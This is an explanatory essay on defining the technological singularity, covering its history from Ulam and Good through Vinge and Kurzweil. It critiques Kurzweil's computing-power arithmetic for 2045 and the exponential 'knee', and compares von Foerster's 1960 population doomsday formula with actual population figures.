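# Defining the technological singularity: growth in computing power or human goals achieved

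## What people have meant by the singularity

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which technology transforms human affairs beyond recognition. In 2026 several prominent executives said it had arrived, and researchers denied it. The two sides shared no definition that could have settled the matter.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a formula gives no finite value. For example, 1/x grows past every limit as x shrinks towards zero. Physicists then used the word for the centre of a black hole, which no outside observer can see. Writers on technology draw on both uses. Some mean growth that seems to rise without limit, others mean a point beyond which nobody can foresee what happens, and many switch between the two.

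### The history of the word

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), a memoir of his late colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The words are Ulam's summary, though later writers often quote them as von Neumann's own. Ulam mentions neither thinking machines nor a date in this summary.

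The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the singularity, though he never used the word, as the writer Nikola Danaylov notes in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012). Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

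The argument has a gap. By definition, the machine designs better machines than any person can, but we cannot tell from the definition whether it can design a machine better than itself, or how much harder each further step becomes.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" to the creation of intelligences greater than our own. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he traced his first use of "technological singularity" to a 1982 panel. In a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he compared the change to a black hole and wrote that once people create such intelligences, the world will "pass far beyond our understanding". He thought science-fiction writers already felt this difficulty, because to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead, they had to imagine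 that a nuclear war had held back progress.

Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), first presented at a NASA symposium, described four ways greater-than-human minds might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast that relied on the steady progress of computer hardware.

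For Vinge, the singularity required superhuman minds, and more powerful hardware was not enough. He read von Neumann as thinking of normal progress, which without superhuman minds would produce only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also imagined a future in which hardware becomes very powerful and then levels off because nobody can automate the design work. He wrote that this future would probably look like a golden age, but that it would also be an end of progress. It would have enormous computing power and perhaps a good deal of what people want, but by Vinge's definition there would have been no singularity.

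The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the term famous and shifted its emphasis to exponential growth in the powers of technology. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of a best-selling book, Kurzweil (2005) described a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep impact, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He calculated the year, 2045, from computing power. He saw the same idea in von Neumann, reading "accelerating" as "exponential", but Ulam's sentence describes only acceleration, which need not be exponential, as with the speed of a falling stone.

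### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal period. Its doubling time, T, describes it completely once the starting amount, X₀, is known. After a time t the quantity is

X(t) = X₀ × 2^(t/T)

A quantity that grows by 100 per cent a year doubles every year, and one that grows by about 41 per cent a year doubles every two years. Ten doublings multiply the starting amount by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by about a million.

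Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with a lake on which lily pads double every few days. The owner sees them covering less than 1 per cent of the water, thinks it is safe to go on holiday, and returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Seven doublings take the lily pads from 1/128 of the lake, or about 0.8 per cent, to all of it.

The last day in the parable is special only because the lake is finite. An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor over any equal stretch of time, early or late. Kurzweil writes of a "knee" at which the trend becomes noticeable, but the position of the knee depends on the scale of the graph. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis is a multiplication, the curve is a straight line with no knee.

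An exponential curve does not reach infinity on any date. Neither does the "double" exponential growth that Kurzweil sees in computing, where the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil acknowledges that growth rates would stay finite, and says the change would look like a rupture to people with unenhanced brains. So anyone who wants to place the singularity on such a curve has to choose the threshold on other grounds.

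### Nine meanings and three schools

The term continued to gain meanings. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg sorted those then in print into nine categories. The right-hand column below adds the kind of observation that would be relevant to each.

| Meaning | The claim | What one would look at |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Long records of technical and economic measures |
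| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | Development times from one generation of tools to the next |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still, in a strong feedback loop | Whether gains in machine intelligence speed up further gains |
| Emergence of superintelligence | An intellect far beyond the best human minds appears | Comparison with the best people, field by field |
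| Prediction horizon | People today cannot foresee what comes after | The record of forecasts |
| Phase transition | Life or society takes on a new form of organisation | A historian's judgement of kind, more than of amount |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis | The size and spacing of crises |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and this is where it begins to slow | Growth rates, some way past the peak |
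| Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity at a finite date | Whether a formula of that kind fits the data |

These are separate claims, and some of them conflict. If technical progress visibly slowed, a believer in the inflexion point would conclude that the singularity had just happened, while a believer in accelerating change would have to doubt the theory. A superintelligence could exist for years without affecting growth statistics. Sandberg also found confusion over whether the word refers to an event, a process or a long historical trend. Few people, if any, think progress will become infinite, but the name has led critics to assume that every version involves a mathematical singularity and to dismiss them all as unphysical. The nine do not include the fulfilment of human aims, such as the end of disease.

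The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already grouped views of the singularity into three broader schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

- Accelerating change. Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, from which people can predict with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive.
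- The event horizon, Yudkowsky's name for Vinge's prediction horizon. Minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about it, just as nobody can know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing at its level.
- The intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until progress runs into physical limits.

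Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support each other, but that the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, suppose someone predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. They are assuming that superhuman minds are predictable and will improve chips no faster than human engineers did.

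Of the strong claims about the singularity, the claim that what follows is totally unpredictable seems the weakest. A spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still expect it to win. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* gives a similar example, in which a terrorist wires a nuclear bomb to a radioactive trigger. The devastation is predictable even though nobody can foresee when the bomb will go off.

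The intelligence explosion is easier to look for. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, suggested watching for progress towards minds that people can copy cheaply and for feedback loops with increasing returns, since even small increasing returns can produce radical growth in the models.

### What it is, what causes it and what would be a sign of it

Much of the confusion about the singularity comes from failing to distinguish what it is, what would cause it and what would count as evidence of it. In Vinge's account, the singularity is the point at which old models of the world fail, superhuman minds cause it, and progress in hardware is evidence of when to expect it. Even Vinge was not entirely consistent, calling superhuman intelligence the "essence" of the singularity in 1993 and the "fundamental reason" for it in the 2001 interview.

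Two definitions tie the word "singularity" to something people might check. Under the computing-growth definition, the singularity comes when computing power, rising along a measured curve, passes a stated level. Under the achieved-goals definition, it comes when technology has fulfilled a stated set of human aims, such as curing disease. Vinge used growth in computing power as evidence for when the singularity would come, whereas the first definition makes that growth the singularity itself. The second does the same with the results people hoped the singularity would bring.

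Kurzweil's writing is compatible with both definitions, growth in computing power and human goals achieved. In a set of questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes intelligent nanorobots overcoming pollution and poverty and greatly lengthening lives. The choice of definition hardly matters to a writer who expects growth in computing power to achieve such goals, but it matters a great deal if computers pass the stated level and people still die of cancer, or if somebody cures cancer using modest computers.

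### Judging a definition

An operational definition defines a term by the procedure for checking whether it applies. For example, mineralogists follow Friedrich Mohs in using a scratch test to compare the hardness of minerals, as the philosopher Georg Brun mentions in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (2015). If one mineral scratches another, it is the harder of the two, and anyone who disagrees can repeat the test.

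The procedure may still measure the wrong thing. Diamond ranks highest on Mohs's scale of scratch resistance, but a hammer will shatter it, so the scale is of little use to an engineer who wants parts that survive blows. Construct validity is the question of whether a measure captures what its users want it to capture. It arises whenever people rely on a proxy, a quantity they measure in place of the thing they care about.

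If we are interested in intelligence, computing power is a proxy for it. Kurzweil concedes that neither brain size nor computer capacity alone determines intelligence, and calls them enabling factors. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. If not, speed can keep rising without any increase in intelligence. Goals need proxies too. Someone who counts a falling death rate as victory over disease overlooks the people who live on in pain.

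In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out four requirements for explication, his term for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* lists them.

- Similarity. The new concept should serve in most of the places where people used the old one. It may depart from ordinary use for good reason, as when biologists stopped counting whales as fish.
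- Exactness. The rules for applying it should be clearer than before. "Warm" leaves room for argument in a way that "25 degrees centigrade" does not.
- Fruitfulness. It should figure in many laws or generalisations, so that knowing it applies tells people something further.
- Simplicity. This ranks below the others and helps to choose between candidates that do well on them.

The encyclopedia gives the word "planet" as an example of a largely unproblematic case. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to be nearly round and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets, so most of the old use survived.

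All four tests are matters of degree, and they can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains that a vague concept has no single correct replacement, only replacements that serve a given purpose better or worse. The tests do reveal real flaws in definitions. An older definition put the singularity at the moment when technology develops fastest, and Yudkowsky asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition. In Carnap's terms, he was questioning the definition's fruitfulness, because nothing further follows from knowing that the moment has come.

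Another philosopher, Peter Strawson, objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that the original problem often arose from the vagueness of ordinary language, so losing the problem does no harm. That reply works less well for the singularity than for the concept of a fish. People who ask whether the singularity has come usually want to know whether human life is about to change beyond recognition. They can learn this from a figure for calculations per second only if someone has shown that such a change accompanies that level of computing power.

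## Defining it by the growth of computing power

Kurzweil's prediction of 2045 is the best-known attempt to date the singularity by computing power. His argument uses four premises to connect a number of calculations per second to a change in human life.

- The price-performance of computing, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys, keeps rising exponentially.
- A computer needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do what a human brain does.
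- Software that puts this capacity to intelligent use will follow the hardware.
- When machine capacity reaches a large enough multiple of human capacity, human life changes beyond recognition.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's name for the tendency behind the rise in price-performance is the "law of accelerating returns". Each advance in a technology makes the next one easier. The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), derives the law for computing. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give

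dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

which is exponential growth. He then lets the resources that people devote to computing, N, grow exponentially as well, so that N = c₃e^(c₄t), and makes the growth of knowledge depend on both, dW/dt = c₂NV. The solution is double exponential:

W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t))

These results depend on strict proportionality. If easy discoveries come first, knowledge might grow at a rate proportional only to the square root of computing power. In the simpler model, W then rises roughly as the square of time, and its percentage growth rate falls every year. If the rate instead rises more than proportionally with computing power, the formula can reach infinity in a finite time, which is called hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil rejects that case because matter and energy seem finite. We can't determine from the algebra which case applies, so the evidence has to come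 from records of real machines.

By Kurzweil's count, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years mid-century and every year by 2005. Engineers sustained this growth through five kinds of hardware, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, switching to a new kind whenever the old one neared its limits.

But the improvements have become more expensive to find. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) cites an estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law survived because companies hired far more researchers and spent far more money. This is compatible with Kurzweil's second model, which includes growing resources, but it means the trend continues only as long as budgets keep growing.

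### The brain and its software

Kurzweil estimated the capacity of the brain by scaling up from small parts of it. One group of engineers had reproduced the way the brain locates sounds, using about 10¹¹ calculations per second. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need around 10¹⁴. A simulation of 10,000 neurons at the University of Texas needed 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10⁴ for each neuron, which makes 10¹⁵ for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons. He chose 10¹⁶ as a cautious estimate. He thought a computer might have to simulate the fine detail of every connection to copy a particular person's mind, and estimated that this would take 10¹⁹. His lowest and highest figures for a whole brain differ by a factor of 100,000.

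Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, about ten years after the hardware, because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a research group's reconstruction of the argument, objects that he never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress, so we cannot tell whether the software would arrive in time.

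Capable software did come, as Kurzweil assumed, but mostly not for the reason he gave. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he credits new algorithms and very large amounts of data for systems that write essays and pass bar exams.

### The sum for 2045

The date comes from simple arithmetic. Kurzweil assumes that the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000. He also assumes a human race of ten billion people, each performing 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

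| Calculations per second | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| What $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| What a year's spending buys (× 10⁹) | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| All human brains together | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| New machines as a multiple of all brains | 1 | 1 billion |

Kurzweil estimates that the computers made in a single year in the early 2030s would match the raw computing capacity of the whole human race. With specialised chips and the use of idle computers, he thinks the capacity might already be a thousand times greater. He does not place the singularity in the early 2030s, because this level of computing "does not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence". He chooses 2045 because he expects the change to be profound by the mid-2040s.

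AI Impacts sees no reason why the events of the 2040s would transform life but those of the 2030s would not, and suggests that a billion-fold multiple makes more sense as an upper bound. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a Letters from Prometheus blog post, adds that Kurzweil never explains why the milestone is a billion rather than a million or a trillion.

I think the passage shows that Kurzweil defines the singularity at least partly by the change in human capability. He places it where that change becomes profound, and he guesses that this will happen when about 10³⁵ calculations per second of new computing capacity are added each year. A definition based purely on computing growth would put the singularity at that level whatever happened next. By Kurzweil's reasoning, the singularity would not have come if computing reached 10³⁵ without the profound change, and it would have come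 early if the change happened at 10²⁸.

The arithmetic has looser joints too. To get from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in 2045, price-performance would have to double about every five months, while Kurzweil usually speaks of doubling every year. The appendix fits a curve to the twentieth-century data:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This formula does not reach 10²⁶ until about 2049. For 2045 it gives roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴, which cuts the multiple from a billion to about 24 million. There is also a confusion between the capacity manufactured each year and the total in existence, but AI Impacts judges that this makes little difference because computers last only a few years.

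### Where the curves stand

Kurzweil calculated that by 2024 a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, which is a doubling about every sixteen months. Doubling every year for eighteen years would have multiplied the amount by about 260,000.

The formula in the appendix gives 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023. That is about 77 times the figure in Kurzweil's later data for the best machine of that year, a Google AI chip, which is about 1.3 × 10¹⁴. In a later talk he quoted an Nvidia chip that works out at about 5 × 10¹⁴, while the formula gives about 200 times as much for 2026, or 10¹⁷.

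Even sixteen months may be too fast a doubling time for ordinary hardware. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports recent analyses that put it at two to three years. AI Impacts' *recent trend in the cost of computing* found 3.7 years, based on prices up to early 2017. The estimates differ partly because people measure different things. Kurzweil plots the record holder at each date, and his latest ones are specialised AI chips, which do a different kind of work from the general-purpose computers earlier in the series.

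The table below starts from 1.3 × 10¹⁴ in 2023 and extends each of these rates.

| Doubling time | Source | What $1,000 buys in 2045 | When $1,000 buys 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | Kurzweil | about 10¹⁹ | about 2076 |
| 2.5 years | middle of the range in *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* | about 6 × 10¹⁶ | about 2122 |
| 3.7 years | AI Impacts | about 8 × 10¹⁵ | about 2169 |

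Letters from Prometheus reaches a similar conclusion, giving 10¹⁹ as the upper limit for 2045 and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ as much more likely. Even at Kurzweil's rate, a trillion dollars of new machines in 2045 would have about a hundred times the capacity of all human brains, rather than a billion times.

The LessWrong post still defends the long-run trend. It adds a recent graphics chip to Kurzweil's old plot, and the line continues almost unbroken from 1900 to 2023. The two findings are compatible because price-performance rose by more than seventeen powers of ten between 1939 and 2023, and a shortfall of two powers of ten is easy to miss on a chart of that scale. The chart is good evidence that computing has become enormously cheaper over a lifetime, but it is too coarse to support a particular year for the singularity.

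Growth in the price-performance of computing is often confused with two other trends, the growth in computation used to train AI systems and the fall in the cost of a given AI result. Training computation is the budget multiplied by price-performance, so a laboratory that tripled its budget every year while price-performance doubled every two years would raise its training computation more than fourfold a year. The cost of a given AI result falls when chips get cheaper and when programmers find more efficient methods. Both trends can therefore move much faster than hardware improves. They may well be better guides to what AI can do, but Kurzweil used neither in his calculation for 2045.

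Kurzweil kept the date anyway, writing that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", but he changed what the singularity is. In the sequel, he defines it as the merging of human brains with AI through layers of artificial neurons in the cloud, which he expects to extend our minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. Letters from Prometheus observes that the sequel still relies on falling computing costs but avoids forecasting how far they will fall.

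He also lowered his estimate of the brain's computing capacity from 10¹⁶ calculations per second to 10¹⁴. In 2005 he had predicted that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain in about 2023. That prediction came true on time under the new estimate, but it fell short by a factor of nearly a hundred under the old one.

### Why the curve has no turning point

Suppose the hardware had stayed on schedule. There would still be a question of why any point on the curve deserves a special name. Write exponential growth as f(t) = Ae^(bt). Then for any interval s,

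f(t + s) = e^(bs) f(t)

So someone who moves along the curve and rescales the vertical axis to match will see exactly the same picture as before.

The "knee" is therefore a feature of the chart, and Kurzweil's chart covers ten units of time. We could draw 2^t over ten doublings and then over twenty, each time scaling the vertical axis to fit the highest value.

| t | 2^t | Height on the 10-doubling chart | Height on the 20-doubling chart |
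|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 0.003% |
| 7 | 128 | 12.5% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | off the chart | 3% |
| 17 | 131,072 | off the chart | 12.5% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | off the chart | 100% |

On the shorter chart, the curve seems to turn upwards at around t = 7. On the longer one, it still looks flat at t = 7 and even at t = 10, and seems to turn upwards at around t = 17. The apparent turn is about three doublings from the right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends.

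Kurzweil's date for the knee of the curve, the point where exponential growth seems to turn steep, has moved later. In 2005 he wrote that information technology was beginning to reach it. In 2024 he wrote that we had entered the "sharply steepening part" of the curve in the early 2020s. The date would shift in the same way for any observer who always judged the curve by looking back from the present.

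Kurzweil's curve is double exponential, so its doubling time shrinks and its later stretches differ from its earlier ones, but it still has no turning point. In his formula, the exponent (apart from the constant −11) is an ordinary exponential, so the same argument applies to the exponent. The doubling time also has not shrunk as much as the formula requires. By 2023 it should have been about eleven months, but Kurzweil reports sixteen.

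The computer scientist Ed Felten makes the point about the knee in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* by noting that exponential growth is common. A bank account that earns 1 per cent a year grows exponentially, doubling about every 70 years, and nobody expects it to cause a break in history. Felten finds the speed of growth in computing remarkable, at some 33 doublings in fifty years, but not the fact that it is exponential. Thorstad adds that exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms. A rise from 2 to 4 is larger than a rise from 1 to 2, but both are increases of 100 per cent.

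In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Modis (2012) accepts that one could define the knee of the growth curve as the moment when growth begins to have a serious impact on society, but he calls this definition subjective and highly uncertain. Kurzweil does something similar when he passes over the 2030s as the date of the singularity.

Modis also has a more ambitious argument, that there are no lasting exponentials at all. In nature, he writes, growth follows an S-curve, because its speed depends both on how much growth has happened and on how much room remains:

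X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Early on, the curve looks just like an exponential. By the time the two differ by 15 per cent, the quantity has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling, so only a sevenfold increase remains. Modis concludes from American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip that the knee falls between 7 and 13 per cent of the ceiling. A quantity at its knee could then grow at most fourteenfold, which is too little for a singularity.

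For price-performance, this prediction has failed badly. If the knee came in 2005, as Kurzweil thought, the rise since then should have stopped at fourteen-fold, but by his figures it has passed 11,000-fold. Modis is surely right that a ceiling exists somewhere, but his method cannot find it in advance, because an exponential that has not begun to bend contains no information about where the ceiling is. His point about the knee holds whether or not growth ever stops.

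### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered this objection in 2006, in an exchange with the writer Kevin Kelly. Kelly's essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, in The Technium, argues that anyone living through exponential growth will see a near-vertical wall just ahead, whatever the year. It includes drawings by Philip Winston, who extended a curve ten years at a time. With each extension, the part that had looked vertical looks almost flat, and a new vertical part appears at the end.

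Kelly also uses Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which the journalist Kevin Drum had extended. The chart plots major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, by how long ago each happened and how much time passed before the next. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. The original chart stops some decades before the present, so Drum continued it to the present, which made the singularity appear to be happening then. Kelly argues that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, he would have found the singularity happening in 1800.

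Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, rightly calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid". On a logarithmic axis of years before the present, equal steps lead from 1,000 years ago to 100, then to 10, then to 1, and never reach the present. Extending the line therefore makes the gaps between events shrink towards zero as they approach whatever date the chart's maker chose as "now". Kelly also mistakes a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes for exponential growth, which appears as a straight line only when the time axis is linear.

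In making this correction, however, Kurzweil says that such charts are meant only to show that change has accelerated. If so, the "Countdown to Singularity" does not count down to a future event, and his argument again depends mainly on price-performance.

Kelly's main objection does not depend on Drum's chart, and Kurzweil largely agrees with it. Kurzweil writes that "an exponential looks the same everywhere" and agrees that the singularity "is not a discrete event", but he denies that this matters. He gives the example of the Arpanet, the research network from which the Internet grew. When it went from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network went from 10 million to 80 million, also in three doublings. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the later one changed ordinary life.

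This is a good reply to anyone who thinks smooth growth cannot have abrupt effects. Water, for example, warms smoothly and then boils. A level can matter even if the curve is smooth there, so Kelly is too quick to conclude that the singularity is a mirage.

Even so, the example does not help the computing-growth definition. We know that 80 million computers mattered more than 80,000 because we can see what people did with them. Nobody could have learned this from the curve, since it is the same in both stretches. So the reply defends the idea of a threshold by relying on knowledge of its consequences, as Kurzweil had already done in rejecting the 2030s.

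He also says that his metaphor was always the event horizon of a black hole, not infinity, since densities there are finite but an outside observer has great difficulty seeing further in. This answers the objection that exponential growth never reaches a mathematical singularity, and brings him closer to Vinge's prediction horizon. But the metaphor gives no reason to choose 10³⁵ over any other number, because nobody has a formula that predicts from calculations per second when forecasting will fail, the way physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies from its mass.

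### A warehouse of idle processors

A thought experiment separates computing power from its usual effects. In one year, factories produce processors with a combined capacity of 10³⁵ calculations per second, but the buyers put them all in a warehouse and never switch them on. People do the same jobs, catch the same illnesses and use the same computers as the year before.

If the singularity is defined strictly by growth in computing power, it has just happened. I doubt anyone on either side of the debate would agree. In Carnap's terms, the definition is exact but not similar enough to the word's existing use, because it applies the word to a year in which human affairs did not change radically.

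People buy computers to use them, so in practice computing capacity and its use rise together. This is a fair reason to treat computing power as a proxy for the singularity, but not to define the singularity by it.

Idle capacity is also common. In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that at least 99 per cent of the capacity of the computers on the Internet was unused, and he hoped that people would learn to harvest it. If that share stayed the same, 99 of every 100 calculations in his total would never be performed.

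The definition would be better if it counted only useful computation. Counting every running processor would not be enough, because the owners of the warehouse could set every machine to add 1 and 1 forever without changing the world outside. Kurzweil also needs the restriction to useful computation, because of his own example of a rock. The atoms in a one-kilogram rock change state so often that he estimates it performs about 10⁴² calculations per second, ten million times the threshold for 2045. He does not conclude that the rock is a singularity, because its activity is random and does no useful work.

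Judging whether computation is useful requires knowing what it is for and whether it achieved that purpose, such as a correct diagnosis or a working drug. A hardware survey cannot provide this information. Kurzweil's promises about disease and ageing describe purposes of this kind. Once they are included in the definition, it depends on whether those goals are achieved rather than on the number of calculations per second.

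The definition can also fail by dating the singularity too late. Suppose price-performance keeps doubling every sixteen months, so that the new machines of 2045 have a hundred times the capacity of all human brains, and that this is enough to transform medicine, work and government. By the billion-fold threshold, the singularity would still be about thirty years away, even though people were already living through those changes.

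### Reading off the date

If we nonetheless accept the definition, a statistician could identify the singularity by multiplying estimated yearly spending on computers by the computing power a dollar buys, corrected for inflation, and checking whether the result exceeds a billion times the estimated capacity of all human brains. Since sales figures come in late and analysts revise them, the announcement would probably follow some time after the event, much as economists often date a recession once it is under way or over.

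An advantage of defining the singularity by the growth of computing power is that people with opposing politics could agree on its date without having to judge whether life had improved. They would first have to agree on some conventions, such as whether to price the best machine or a typical one, and how to compare a simple operation on an AI chip with a more precise one on an ordinary processor.

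The brain's capacity is the hardest convention to settle. Kurzweil's estimates run from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹, a factor of 100,000, which is between sixteen and seventeen doublings. The choice of estimate moves the date by 22 years if each doubling takes sixteen months, and by about 61 years if each takes 3.7 years. The choice matters less when growth is faster, which is one reason the 2045 forecast looked more robust in 2005 than it does now.

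The date could arrive without anyone noticing. Kurzweil described a different sign in his questions and answers about the 2005 book, saying that progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow "will mark the Singularity". People might well notice that, but it depends on what they can understand and could come long before or after the billion-fold mark.

Kelly thinks that any great transition would be hard to see from inside. He illustrates this with a story about cavemen 100,000 years ago, one of whom announces that they are talking, while the others have no idea what he means. If the singularity is defined by the growth of computing power, a statistician with the right data on computing prices could announce that it had happened and be correct by definition, but others could reasonably ask what difference it made.

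## Curves that reach infinity on a date, and whether data can reveal one

Kurzweil had to choose a threshold for the singularity because no point on an exponential curve is special. A hyperbolic curve does have a special point. Its simplest form is

x(t) = k / (t* − t)

where x is the growing quantity, k sets the scale and t* is a date. As t approaches t*, the denominator shrinks towards zero and x passes every finite value. That makes t* a mathematical singularity, and a statistician can estimate it from the record of x without deciding how much x would be enough to change the world.

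The yearly increase in x is k/(t* − t)², which equals x²/k, so when x doubles, the increase quadruples. The percentage growth rate is 1/(t* − t) a year, or about 1.6 per cent with 64 years to go and 12.5 per cent with eight. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time. From 64 years out, the doublings take 32 years, 16, 8, 4 and so on, so infinitely many fit into the 64 years. On an exponential curve, every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many would take forever.

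A simple way to look for a hyperbola in data is to plot the reciprocal of the quantity, 1/x, against time. For a hyperbola, 1/x = (t* − t)/k, so the plot is a straight line that falls to zero at t*.

### The doomsday of November 2026

The best-known date from such a curve, 13 November 2026, has passed. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science* in November 1960. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that day, and wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". The historian Alan MacEachern (2026) recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that newspapers around the world discussed the paper. The comic strip *Pogo* also took it up.

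The argument starts from the usual model of a population, dN/dt = aN, where a is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists often let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete, and this produces an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were different because they can communicate. A larger population can form a larger coalition against hunger and other hazards, so they let a rise with N, as a = a₀N^(1/k). Solving the equation gives

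N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

They fitted the constants to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got t₀ = 2026.87, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.99. Because k is so close to 1, the curve is very nearly the simple hyperbola. The estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of it.

In the middle of 2000, for example, 26.37 years remained. Raising 26.37 to the power 0.99 gives 25.5, and 179 billion divided by 25.5 is 7.0 billion. The table compares such values with real population figures from FRED's *Population, Total for World*, a World Bank series, for 1960 and 1975, *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024) for 2000 and 2020, and StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) for 2026.

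| Middle of | Years left | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Formula ÷ real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| 1975 | 51.4 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.89 |
| 2000 | 26.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 1.14 |
| 2020 | 6.4 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| 2026 | 0.4 | about 480 | 8.3 | 58 |

For three decades the formula's population estimates were, if anything, too low. Umpleby's 1987 *Science* article was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, found the population still ahead of the formula at the halfway point in 1994. MacEachern, interviewed by Gibbs (2026) for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, dates the formula's first loss of accuracy to about 1993. The two accounts are compatible because the actual and predicted population curves crossed around that time.

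The crossing hid a gap in growth rates that had been widening for years. A hyperbola needs the percentage growth rate to keep climbing, but the data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that world population growth had peaked in the 1960s. By 2000 the formula required growth of 3.8 per cent a year, and the real rate was 1.4 per cent. Anyone watching the growth rate could have seen the forecast failing well before the totals diverged.

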